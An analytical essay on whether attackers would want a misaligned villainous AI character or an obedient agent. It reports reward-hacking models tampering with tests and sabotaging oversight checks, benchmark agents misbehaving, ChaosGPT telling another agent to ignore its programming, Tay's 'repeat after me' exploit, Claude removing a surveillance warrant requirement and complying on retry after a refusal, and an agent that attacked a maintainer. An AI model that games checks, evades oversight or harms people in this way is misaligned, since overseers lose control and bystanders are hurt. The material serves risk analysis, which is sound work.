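A disloyal character is dangerous to its operator only if it can act on its disloyalty. AI safety researchers disagree about how well a model playing a villain could do this. They mostly ask whether such a model could undermine the people meant to supervise it, but their arguments also apply to an attacker who runs one.

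Sceptics point out that the model is imitating a villain. It draws the character from human writing, so its skill at treachery probably won't go far beyond that of the people and fictional characters it has read about. It also hasn't been trained with rewards for successfully gaining power. A system pursuing a bad goal would do best to behave perfectly until it could act, whereas the misaligned models in these experiments give themselves away by making hateful remarks and recommending crimes. Sceptics therefore worry about systems that deceive their supervisors because it helps them reach a goal, rather than systems that imitate villains. They also expect characters to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which moves a model further from the text it first learned to imitate.

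Others reply that a character can also have a goal, and that hiding from supervisors may help the character reach it. They also doubt that imitation sets a firm limit on ability. Today's AI assistants can do things that no character in their training text could do, such as calling software tools in the right format, yet in other ways they still behave like characters. If training can give a helpful assistant new skills without changing its personality, it might be able to do this for a villain too. And because a model first learns to pursue goals by predicting what people do, later training may build on its characters instead of replacing them.

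Some of the experimental evidence supports the sceptics. The toxic persona often sounds comically evil, and the models that Yi and colleagues tested tended to show crude aggression instead of cunning. An operator would quickly notice a character like that. But OpenAI's models trained on subtly wrong advice gave satirical or absurd answers no more than 3% of the time, and they were just as misaligned as the models that gave such answers more often. An operator who induced a character this way would have much less warning.

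The dispute also matters less to an attacker than to an AI company. The sceptics question whether a misaligned character could outwit careful supervisors or even take over the world. Ruining a theft would take much less skill, since the character would only need to leave evidence of the thief's identity or delete what he wanted to steal. Human accomplices have done this without any special skill. Operators who give an agent only a general goal and don't fully understand the systems they are attacking, as in some of Anthropic's cases, would be especially easy to cheat.

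### Losing control without a villain

An operator can also lose control of an agent that has no hostile aims. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes learns to get a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI researchers studied a version of the reasoning model o3-mini that had learned to do this on programming problems. The training software did not detect when the model tampered with the tests meant to check its work, and by the end of training the model was cheating about 80% of the time.

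This model scored 0% on the same misalignment test that the bad-advice models failed so badly. It did not recommend crimes or express any wish to harm people. But when the researchers gave it a goal that conflicted with a safety check, such as making a system run faster, it was about three times as likely to sabotage the check as a version that hadn't learned to cheat:

| Model | Sabotages oversight | Claims results from tools it doesn't have |
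|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, learned to cheat | 32.8% | 27.1% |
| o3-mini, did not learn to cheat | 10.4% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, trained on examples of cheating | 45.7% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o, trained on honest solutions | 22.9% | 6.6% |

Criminals would be as exposed to this risk as anyone else. The spies in the GTG-1002 campaign relied on approval points to keep control of their agents. An agent might skip those points to finish faster, even while working toward the spies' goal. Even the versions that hadn't learned to cheat sabotaged oversight in some tests, so an attacker can't avoid the problem just by choosing a model without that training.

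Overreach in pursuit of a goal is not completely distinct from villainy, since it may also bring out a little of the bad character. The toxic persona was somewhat more active in the GPT-4o model trained to cheat than in its honest counterpart, though less active than in the models trained on bad advice.

Whether an agent misbehaves also depends on its circumstances. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents from several developers in situations that contained a threat, an opportunity to misbehave, both or neither. Misbehaviour was usually most common when both were present and close to zero when neither was. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of cases with both, although only 30% of its responses showed that it had fully reasoned through the situation. Two small versions of GPT-5.4 misbehaved at least as often with an opportunity alone as with both.

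An attacker's agent is likely to have many opportunities to misbehave, since its job is to collect passwords, get into other people's systems and avoid being stopped. The attacker can remove some of these opportunities by giving the agent narrower permissions, but that also limits what it can steal. He can't rely on someone else's experience either, because *AM-Bench* found that no two models had the same weaknesses.

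The obedient tool is therefore less obedient than its name suggests, and the fidelity of 0.9 in the earlier examples may be too high for a long, complicated job. This narrows the gap between the tool and the misaligned character only if the character avoids the same failures, and there is no obvious reason why it would. Running on the same model, the character could take the same shortcuts while also pursuing its own aims.

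## Saboteurs and people who want mass destruction

Thieves, fraudsters and spies need something specific from an attack, such as money or documents, and an agent with its own aims could deprive them of it. Someone who only wants to cause damage has less reason to worry about that, so if any attackers prefer a misaligned character to an obedient tool, they are probably in this group. But people in the group want very different kinds of damage, and most are more particular about it than they seem.

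### Five kinds of destructive attacker

A saboteur with a specific target, such as a former employee who wants to ruin one firm, is in much the same position as the extortionist. Damage to other firms doesn't help her and could lead the police to her.

A saboteur who accepts any kind of damage would find an obedient tool and a misaligned character about equally useful, as long as unexpected behavior never hurts her. She would prefer the character if it offered even one other advantage.

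An ideologue who wants many deaths usually wants to kill members of one group and spare the group he supports, and he may hope to win over the public afterwards. His violence can look indiscriminate to everyone else even though he would consider it a disaster to kill certain people.

Someone who wants human extinction is not an ideal user of a villainous character, even though he has no side to protect, because extinction is an extremely demanding goal. By his standard, an attack that killed a million people and put every government on alert would be a failure, and it would make a second attempt harder. In the payoff formula, his $W$ (the value of the agent's other behaviour) is therefore close to zero, and his $L$ (the loss from off-target actions) is large. He would value a smaller disaster only if he thought it made extinction more likely.

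The fifth attacker wants AI to replace humanity. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) discusses whether such an outcome would be bad. This attacker has the clearest reason to want an AI with independent aims, because an AI that only follows orders leaves a human in charge, which is what he wants to end. Even so, he may not want a villain that recommends petty crime, since he presumably hopes for a successor that is better than humanity in some way. He might also find an obedient tool more useful at first, to help him build the successor.

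An independent character could continue after these attackers die or go to prison, act without requiring further skill or nerve from them, and extend their reach.

| Attacker | Persistence | Action without skill or nerve | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur with a chosen target | Useful until the target is ruined | Useful if she might lose her nerve | Little use beyond the target |
| Saboteur who accepts any damage | More chances to do damage | Useful | Useful |
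| Ideologue who wants many deaths | Useful, but he can't redirect it if politics change | Useful | Dangerous to his own side |
| Person who wants extinction | Probably essential, as the work could take years | Very useful, as few people could do it alone | Essential |
| Person who wants AI to replace humanity | Part of the goal | Part of the goal | Essential |

### What independence would add

One of the main arguments for obedience is that an attacker benefits from dynamic alignment, meaning that the agent's goals change when his do. This argument is weaker if the attacker dies, because his goals no longer change and an agent that shares them at the moment of his death could be just as good.

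But an obedient agent can also keep working on its last orders. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, GTG-10007, whose AI agents looked for security flaws and gathered documents while the operators were away. The group saved its target lists and standing instructions between sessions, and thirteen of the agents ran on a schedule. The operators came back to read the results, but if they hadn't, the agents would presumably have carried on until somebody closed the accounts or stopped paying for the servers, which a villainous character would also depend on.

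A character must also stick to the aim that made it attractive. Suppose that an agent stays in operation from one week to the next with probability $s$, and that each week it abandons the attacker's aim for something else with probability $d$. Counting the first week, the expected number of weeks it spends on that aim is

$$\frac{1}{1-s(1-d)}$$

If $s$ is 0.95, the AI works on the aim for about 17 weeks when $d$ is 0.01 and about seven weeks when $d$ is 0.1. After the attacker dies, an independent character serves their aim better than an obedient agent with standing orders only if it drifts less or is better at staying in operation. The experiments on induced characters mostly used short conversations, so they don't provide a value for $d$.

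Losing one's nerve is a more promising reason to want independence. A person who starts an obedient agent and then has second thoughts can tell it to stop, whereas a character with its own reasons to do harm might refuse. Someone who doubted his own resolve might want to bind himself in this way. Suppose he expects to call off an obedient agent with probability $h$. If only the intended harm matters to him and the other costs are equal, he should prefer the character when

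$$h > 1 - \frac{q_{\text{character}}}{q_{\text{tool}}}$$

With the fidelities of 0.4 and 0.9 from the earlier examples, he would have to expect to change his mind more than 55% of the time. An attacker who is that unsure may never start. He could also give up his access to an obedient agent, which would keep him from backing out without making the agent less reliable.

A villainous AI agent is no more skilled than an obedient one, because both run on the same sort of model and an obedient agent can also suggest ideas, as Claude did with the Monterrey water utility. The villainous agent also has no greater reach, unless it comes up with targets or methods that an obedient agent with the same orders would miss.

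### The case that a few people are enough

Even if very few people would want an independent villain, they could matter a great deal. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether some level of technology would almost certainly bring devastation to civilisation. His example of "easy nukes" imagines a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be simple to make. The argument runs roughly as follows:

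1. People's motives vary so widely that somebody is willing to do almost any destructive thing. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation, even at great cost to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual".
2. A technology appears that lets any of these people cause mass destruction cheaply and easily.
3. The world has no reliable way to stop all of them. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of Bostrom's argument, lists weak global governance among the conditions he assumes.
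4. Somebody therefore uses the technology, and civilisation is unlikely to survive.

Yum (2024) points out in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* that nuclear weapons would be hard to ban if they were easy to make, since governments might have to close every university physics department.

Mind Matters (2021) quotes an essay in which Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe list hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion and delusion among the motives of the apocalyptic residual. An extortionist who threatens a city wants the city to pay, so he needs a weapon he can refrain from using. A person who wants revenge has particular people in mind. Only some members of the residual would be content with an agent that chose its own victims.

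The philosopher Émile Torres has studied more closely who these people might be, including religious extremists who expect an apocalypse, radical environmentalists, people who would end all life to prevent suffering, and loners with a grudge against everyone. IEET's *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, an essay by Torres, also puts artificial intelligence itself first among four kinds of agent that might cause human extinction. Such an AI might be hostile or indifferent to people.

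A thought experiment in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) shows why small numbers can matter. In a world of 10 billion people, 500 have a button that would cause total destruction. Torres uses it to discuss accidents, but the arithmetic also works for malice. If each person independently has a 1% chance of pressing the button in a given period, the probability that at least one does so is

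$$1-(1-0.01)^{500}\approx 0.993$$

In their 2023 paper *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside warned that people could deliberately release AI agents with dangerous goals. They cited ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody instructed to destroy humanity, and noted that some prominent technologists would welcome AI as humanity's successor. In his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also included people with genocidal intentions among the possible causes of a dangerous autonomous AI. He thought that working out how to make AI safe would not be enough if such a person could still build or instruct an unsafe one.

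Both warnings cover an obedient agent told to kill people as well as a character that wants to kill them. The difference matters for Bostrom's argument, in which only people have the motive. A villainous character would have its own motive, and anyone could copy the character. Someone who ran a copy out of curiosity could cause harm he never wanted. So a single member of the residual could, in principle, add to the number of dangerous agents without recruiting anyone. For someone who wants extinction, this is probably the best argument for a character over a tool.

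### Why malevolent people might prefer well-behaved AI

Yum's paper gives destructive people a reason to want the opposite. It considers language agents, AI systems that keep their goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary written language. Their supporters think this makes them easier to align, because a designer can state a goal in words and then read the agent's reasoning. Yum replies that a malevolent designer gets the same benefits:

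- If language agents make it easier to align AI with people's intentions in general, they make it easier to align AI with destructive intentions.
- Armies, governments and criminals already have strong incentives to use such systems.
- Harmful AI is therefore more likely to appear.

This part of the argument is fairly convincing. Yum also claims that language agents would probably do more harm than good, because some disasters are irreversible, criminals can ignore the rules that slow down beneficial uses, and causing damage is easier than maintaining improvements. As Yum admits, that claim is much more speculative, since it requires estimating how likely each outcome is.

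Yum's most relevant example is a powerful organisation that wants to build a biological weapon with AI. It might hold back because it fears a mistake. If it could read the system's plans, it would feel safer and might go ahead, even if it were not actually safer. The organisation would have good reason to avoid a villainous character, whose written plans could be lies.

Yum also considers the objection that misaligned AI is already dangerous enough that deliberate misuse adds little danger. Yum replies that many failures of misaligned AI are harmless, such as a program for writing Christmas carols that produced nonsense and a translator that mangled a name. But an AI that reliably follows destructive orders is almost always dangerous. This is another reason to expect a low $W$ for a saboteur.

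These examples come from weak systems, though, and a capable agent's mistakes could be much more serious. An induced villain's departures from the plan are also more likely to hurt somebody than a faulty translator's. Yum's comparison shows that unreliability alone is a poor weapon, but it doesn't show how useful an agent that is both unreliable and malicious would be to a destructive person.

### How rare and how capable such people are

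The usual reply to Bostrom's argument is that people who want mass destruction are rare and seldom able to carry it out. A rough estimate of the number who are both willing and able is

$$n = N \times m \times k$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $m$ is the share with the motive, and $k$ is the share of those who have the means. With 8 billion people, a motive held by one in a million and means held by one in a thousand of those, $n$ is eight. These figures are invented, but they show that rarity gives limited protection by itself. If AI raised $k$ to one in ten, $n$ would be 800 without anyone becoming more malicious.

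An obedient tool can raise $k$ at least as well as a villainous character can, so the argument for taking the apocalyptic residual seriously applies first to models whose refusals have been removed. It is a reason to worry about villainous characters only if they give people in the residual some further advantage.

There are reasons to doubt that AI raises $k$ so much. *Who shapes global risk*, an essay on responsibility for global catastrophes, observes that very few groups usually have the power to cause one. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, now argues for studying would-be destroyers together with those most responsible for the danger, whom the researcher Luke Kemp calls "Agents of Doom". Such powerful organisations mostly want profit or security and would have little use for an agent that worked against them.

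Anthropic notes in its account of biological misuse that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, while skilled users hide their purposes behind research that could plausibly be beneficial. It describes five cases of concerning biological research, but the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant any harm. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a mass murderer would want from a model.

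Anthropic also cites the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Their superiors had to deceive them because many might have refused or worked less willingly if they had known the truth. A model that never refuses removes this obstacle. It wouldn't need to share the superiors' hatred of the enemy, just as the scientists didn't need to.

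### Two bombings in 2025

The first of two attacks took place in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel just before the truck exploded. Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. The explosion slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel. The later police report, summarised in The Black Vault's *Las Vegas police release full report on Cybertruck explosion*, counts six injured.

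The local sheriff called Livelsberger's case the first he knew of in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build such a device, according to MPR News (2025). OpenAI said ChatGPT had given Livelsberger publicly available information and warned him against illegal activity, according to Scripps News' *Investigators soldier used AI to plan Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion*. The two accounts are compatible, and both describe him using the chatbot to look up information.

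In his notes, he called the explosion a stunt and a "wake up call" for the country, and officials concluded from his writings that he didn't intend to kill anyone else, NBC10 Boston reports. A misaligned character that made the attack deadlier would have ruined his message.

The second attacker's ideology was much closer to that of someone who wants extinction. On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured several other people and destroyed the building. According to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Bartkus believed that people should not be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist.

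Records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus had researched explosives almost four months earlier. Prosecutors say he also had help from Daniel Park, who shared his views. They accused Park of sending him large quantities of chemicals and of staying at his house for two weeks, running experiments with him in the garage. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025) report in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* that the two men had met in fringe online forums.

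If the allegations are true, Bartkus had an accomplice, Park, who shared his aims. An induced character would offer roughly that kind of support. Park also had his own interests, and he flew to Europe four days after the bombing, whereas a committed character might have stayed. But Park's most important contributions were physical, and no chatbot could have made them. A character couldn't have posted a parcel without finding a person or company to do it.

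Bartkus apparently thought nobody should exist, yet he attacked a fertility clinic rather than a random crowd. This suggests that even someone with so general a grievance may want a particular target. The clinic was closed at the time, no embryos were damaged, and the attack killed only Bartkus, which shows that someone can hold such a belief and be far from able to act on it.

Neither man seems to have wanted an AI to act for him. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both attacks came before agents were as capable and widely available as they are now, and because investigators have released only short descriptions of the chats. But both men planned to die, so an AI that could keep acting afterward had obvious potential value to them, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that either tried to arrange this.

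### A hacktivist and two groups of weapons engineers

Anthropic's 2026 cases involve attackers who did have agents. One, GTG-50029, was a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) working alone. In spring 2026, this attacker went after European political parties, media, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys and had 42 targets. The attacker got into the internal systems of at least 14.

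The attacker directed agents that examined targets, reviewed code and checked results from different AI models. One theft yielded about 140,000 records, some revealing people's political opinions. The attacker then used Claude to build a search engine over tens of millions of rows of stolen data and published it on the dark web. Visitors could search by name for people connected with the political movement.

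This is sabotage by an ideologue, and it greatly harmed people's privacy. It also depended on accuracy, because a search engine that exposed the wrong people, or the attacker's own allies, would have harmed the cause. The attacker wrote tests for the software, which suggests that only specific damage would do. To keep access to one victim's systems, the attacker tampered with the victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. This was another way to get persistence without an agent that had its own aims.

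The people in the weapons cases were willing to see others die. A group in Russia, GTG-27005, used Claude Code to develop software for a swarm of explosive drones. A small language model on board could choose targets, including people, and trigger the detonation without a human decision. The group gave up control of individual decisions to kill, but still tried to control which side the drones attacked. It trained the system to distinguish enemies from friends and put Russian equipment on a list of things not to attack.

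The work had reached simulations and tests on real circuit boards. Anthropic thinks the developers were freelancers and not part of the Russian state, though they claimed to have received money from Russian government bodies. Anthropic couldn't confirm that claim.

A group in northern Yemen, GTG-87001, used several copies of Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It assigned one copy to write code, another to do research and a third to review the first one's work. The group fired a guided rocket in a test that appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. They wanted weapons that would go where they aimed them. A copy of Claude with a hidden agenda would have been a serious threat to them, especially if it was the reviewer.

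None of these people wanted human extinction, so we can't learn from their cases how someone who did would use an agent. But the cases do show that people with violent or destructive aims can still put a good deal of effort into accuracy.

### Tyrants and sadists

A tyrant wants control above all, and may see an independent AI as a rival. He depends on officials, soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order or join a coup. An obedient AI agent could do some of their work without either risk, but a villainous one might join a coup too. A tyrant therefore probably has more to gain from obedience than any other attacker in this section.

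Several of Anthropic's surveillance cases fit this description. One customer, probably a consultant in Mali, used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. At his request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes reports on individuals. The system works with models on the government's own computers, so it kept running after Anthropic banned the account.

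Chinese security bodies and a suspected contractor controlled Claude's work down to its vocabulary. The contractor told Claude to write "Taiwan authorities" instead of "Taiwan government" and to put quotation marks around phrases such as "human rights violations". In another case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but the user tried again and got advice that named ten private citizens for the police to control. The character that the contractor gave Claude to play was a senior analyst serving the Chinese government.

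In the Central African Republic, a Russian-run propaganda operation used Claude to manage its human staff. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and wrote the criteria for scoring staff articles. The operators scored the articles themselves, then asked Claude whom to keep and whom to dismiss. Operators this concerned about the loyalty of their staff are unlikely to want an AI that might betray them.

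A sadist is harder to classify because he may enjoy cruelty that he didn't order, which would give the agent's surprises some value to him and raise his $W$. But many sadists presumably want to choose the victim and watch the suffering, and a character that hid its actions or turned on them would frustrate them. A cruel but loyal persona would suit them better, because it would be willing to hurt other people but would still stop, continue or change victims when told.

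A tyrant's one possible use for an agent that answers to nobody is to preserve his rule after his death. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to replace the old gods with a single god, Aten, and his successors restored the old religion. A modern Akhenaten might want an AI that would enforce his wishes forever and refuse orders from the next ruler. It would have to disobey everyone else but stay completely faithful to him, and he wouldn't be there to correct it if its goals changed.

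## People who want a spectacle

Even destructive attackers usually care whom they harm, so an agent that picks its own targets can ruin their plans. Someone who mainly wants an audience has less to fear from unexpected behavior. When an AI agent announces that it intends to wipe out humanity, people take notice partly because it seems to have come up with the idea itself. A villainous character may therefore serve this kind of attacker better if it departs from its instructions.

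### When surprises are worth more than the plan

A prankster could value unplanned behaviour ($W$) at more than the plan and the cost of surprises together ($V + L$), which is when the payoff formula favours a misaligned character. Suppose he values a scripted performance at 40 and an unscripted one at 100, and surprises cost him 10 because somebody might trace the agent to him. With the same access, running costs and fidelities as before, he gets:

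- Tool: $0.5 \times [0.9 \times 40 + 0.1 \times (100 - 10)] - 5 = 17.5$
- Character: $0.5 \times [0.4 \times 40 + 0.6 \times (100 - 10)] - 5 = 30$

The same reasoning applies to someone who wants to embarrass the company behind a model or warn the public about AI. Either message is more convincing if nobody appears to have told the AI to misbehave.

If half the surprises are too dull to watch, though, both options are worth 15.

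Some developers value unpredictability too. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes how Microsoft made its chatbot Tay unpredictable and irrational so that it would seem more human. A researcher on the project called it entertainment.

An audience responds to what it thinks the AI is doing, so a prankster could write the AI's villainous lines himself, though he would risk being found out. *The Moral Act of Attributing Agency to Nonhumans* discusses Horse_ebooks, a Twitter account whose fans believed it was a bot and felt betrayed when they learned that a person had been running it.

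Let $S$ be the value of a successful spectacle and $u$ the probability that a real misaligned character does something worth watching. A fake always gives a good show, but someone exposes it with probability $x$, in which case it is worth nothing and the attacker loses $F$. The real character is better when $uS > (1-x)S - xF$, or

$$u > 1 - x\left(1 + \frac{F}{S}\right)$$

If $x$ is 0.3 and $F$ equals $S$, the real character has to perform only 40% of the time. If nobody could ever expose the fake, $x$ would be zero and the attacker would have no reason to use a real one. But a person who is curious about what an unsupervised AI will do would still want a real one, because a fake he made himself couldn't surprise him.

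### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT and posted a video of it on YouTube. ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that turns a language model into an agent by repeatedly prompting it to plan and carry out the next step. Auto-GPT could search the web, save files as memory, run code and hand work to other agents. Its usual purpose was to develop business ideas, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

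The user cast the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its five goals were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality. The user chose "continuous mode", which let it keep going without approval. The Quint reports that the program displayed a warning that it might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The user typed "y" to continue, according to Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT*.

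Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT then searched for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. Later it started a second GPT-3.5 agent to do more research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the second agent and told it to ignore its programming. When this failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching the web. The Decoder notes that ChaosGPT planned to stay within the law when manipulating the public.

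When Vice published its article, ChaosGPT had posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* pointed out that the agent had neither the intelligence nor the means to use a dangerous weapon. Agents at the time were poor at long-term planning and repeated their mistakes.

AI agents have improved a great deal since ChaosGPT. METR, which tests them, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that GPT-4, a newer model than the one behind ChaosGPT, could complete tasks of about 3.5 minutes half the time. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave a figure of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though the tests were unreliable beyond 16 hours. An agent that fails half the time might still entertain a prankster, though it would worry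 a thief. Agents in Anthropic's misuse cases have also needed little supervision to break into companies.

ChaosGPT achieved nothing as an attack, but it drew a large audience. Know Your Meme counted more than 119,000 views of its video in a week, and its Twitter account later passed 7,000 followers, according to IFLScience. The user's motive is unknown, but someone who sincerely wanted human extinction would have had little reason to publish the attempt and would have wanted a more capable agent.

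ChaosGPT was also fairly obedient, since its user asked for a villain that would try to destroy humanity and it tried to do so. A person who wants this kind of show may therefore need only an obedient model that plays a villain and has enough freedom to improvise.

### How users turned Tay abusive

Much of what made Microsoft's chatbot Tay offensive came from its audience. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the personality of a young American woman, and it learned from the people who talked to it. It was soon praising Hitler. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. Neff and Nagy report that by then, users of the message board 4chan had been sharing ways to make it say offensive things.

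Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a personal blog, reconstructed the day from 4chan threads. Users started goading Tay at 11 a.m., but for several hours their abuse had little effect. Then at about 4:50 p.m. somebody discovered that Tay would repeat any message that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan.

Tay was often following an order when it posted its most notorious tweets. They caused a scandal because they appeared under Tay's name, so readers could take them for its own opinions. Neff and Nagy studied 1,000 tweets about Tay and found that people tended to see it either as a victim of its users or as a threat. Some compared it to the rogue machines of science fiction.

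Repetition doesn't explain all of Tay's remarks. CNN (2016) reported that other users tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful statements, and a press report in the AI Incident Database noted that some of its stranger remarks were not copies. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Reason (2016) doubted this, since people don't need to coordinate to provoke a chatbot for laughs. Another report in the database describes a 4chan post that urged users to flood Tay with abuse, which is loose coordination. Either way, each participant needed only a few minutes and no technical skill.

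### Who wrote the Moltbook manifestos

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. People could read it, but only agents were supposed to post. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that keeps an agent's personality in a text file and prompts the agent every few hours to browse and write.

An account named "evil" posted a manifesto headed "TOTAL PURGE" that called AI agents "the new gods", according to The Standard. It included a four-step plan for human extinction, nextpit reports, though most of the agents that replied were dismissive or incoherent. The investor Bryan Johnson took it more seriously, sharing a screenshot and calling it "terrifying", according to Futurism.

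It is unclear whether a person told the account what to write. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents. Wiz's researcher could also pose as any agent on the site, and nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. Another Fortune article (2026) covered three viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led back to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Complex reports that Peter Girnus says he wrote another widely shared manifesto himself in 20 minutes, but this is unverified.

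Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human from machine activity by timing. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and a person who steps in to prompt it will disturb them. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the average gap between an account's posts and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those gaps. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test and 54.8% human-influenced. The first account to post anti-human material scored 0.881, in the unclear range.

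A security breach then forced the site offline for about two days and reset every agent's login. Li compared how common six viral themes were before and after:

| Theme | Timing of the first account to post it | How many times rarer after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-human manifestos | Unclear | 7.22 |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.93 |
| Crustafarianism, a joke religion | Irregular | 2.88 |
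| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.53 |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.48 |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.55 |

Li concludes that people had been keeping the manifestos going, because anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of all posts once owners had to reconnect their agents. This conclusion is plausible but not very secure. Posts using "my human", a phrase the site's own instructions had suggested, declined more than three themes that Li attributes to people. Scheduled agents also needed their owners to log them in again, and Li's paper contradicts itself about which kind of agent came back first. Li also had no posts of known origin to check the method against.

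We also can't tell from timing who created a character. An owner could write a hatred of humanity into the personality file once and never touch the agent again, and its posts would look autonomous. So Li's results are evidence against the idea that the agents turned hostile by themselves, but we can't tell from them how many owners deliberately gave their agents a hostile persona.

A few busy accounts can also make a network look hostile. *Form Without Function* (2026) classed 27.6% of Moltbook's content as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and ten accounts produced about a fifth of that content. Those accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so voting did little to discourage them.

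### Harm that nobody planned

A person who stages a stunt may not want anyone hurt, but may still take few precautions if an accident would hurt only strangers.

The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* is a programmer's account of being targeted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. He had rejected code that the agent submitted to Matplotlib, a widely used software library. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word attack on his character. Its operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The operator had set the agent up to fix scientific software and mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, often telling it to deal with things itself.

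The agent's personality file included the description "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down, but no instruction to be malicious. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. The target, who did not have a full log of what the agent did, estimates a 75% chance that it acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI.

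The operator took some precautions, but mainly to protect themselves. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts to keep their personal data safe, and switched between AI companies so no single provider could see everything it was doing. Nothing comparable protected the people the agent wrote about, and the operator left it running for six days after the attack appeared. The target suspects the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it.

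ChaosGPT was harmless because it was weak, and its user seems to have relied on that. Someone who repeated the stunt with a current agent might also assume it was too weak to do harm, even though agents can now overstep their instructions in much more damaging ways. As in Bostrom's argument, severe harm would require only one person to ask a sufficiently capable AI for it. The Center for AI Safety called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" when it discussed ChaosGPT. People who might ask as a joke probably far outnumber those who would mean it. If one such stunt in a thousand went badly wrong, a thousand independent stunts would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one disaster.

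The risk is smaller if the person is watching and willing to intervene. An entertainer who sees his agent do something dangerous can switch it off, whereas a committed saboteur would let it continue. ChaosGPT also used OpenAI's official service, so the company could have cut it off. Neither safeguard helps much if the agent runs on a private server while its owner is asleep.

### Whether stunts give useful warnings

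Some people think public failures like these do good by exposing weaknesses before they become more dangerous. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), regarded Moltbook as an early warning system for AI agents. Tay became a standard example for security specialists and appears in a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, a copy of which is hosted by Hack Liberty. Tay's failure caused Microsoft some embarrassment, but a similar failure in a system that handles medical records would do much more harm.

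There was a warning two years before Microsoft released Tay. NDTV describes a 2014 online game, Bot or Not?, whose chatbot also learned from its players and ran into trouble after it became popular on Reddit. The lesson from Tay's failure was also unclear. The catalogue attributes the failure to users corrupting the data from which Tay learned, but many of Tay's worst tweets came from the command to repeat a message. A developer could quickly remove that command, but filtering everything a chatbot learns is much harder.

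Security researchers can often find the same weaknesses without a stunt. The serious problem at Moltbook was that outsiders could read private data and take over agents' accounts. Wiz discovered this by examining the site, then helped to fix it. MITRE describes a flaw in MathGPT, a program that answers math questions, that could have let an attacker steal the key to its paid AI service. The developers reduced the danger after the flaw was disclosed.

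A stunt can reach people who would never read a security report. This helps someone who wants to warn the public, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate how independently the AI acted. If the audience later learns that a person wrote the AI villain's lines, they may pay less attention to the next warning, even if it is genuine.

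## Characters planted in other people's agents

ChaosGPT's user chose the model, set its goals and could have switched it off. Someone who plants a character in a company's assistant gives up most of that control, but has less reason to want obedience because the company is both the operator and the victim.

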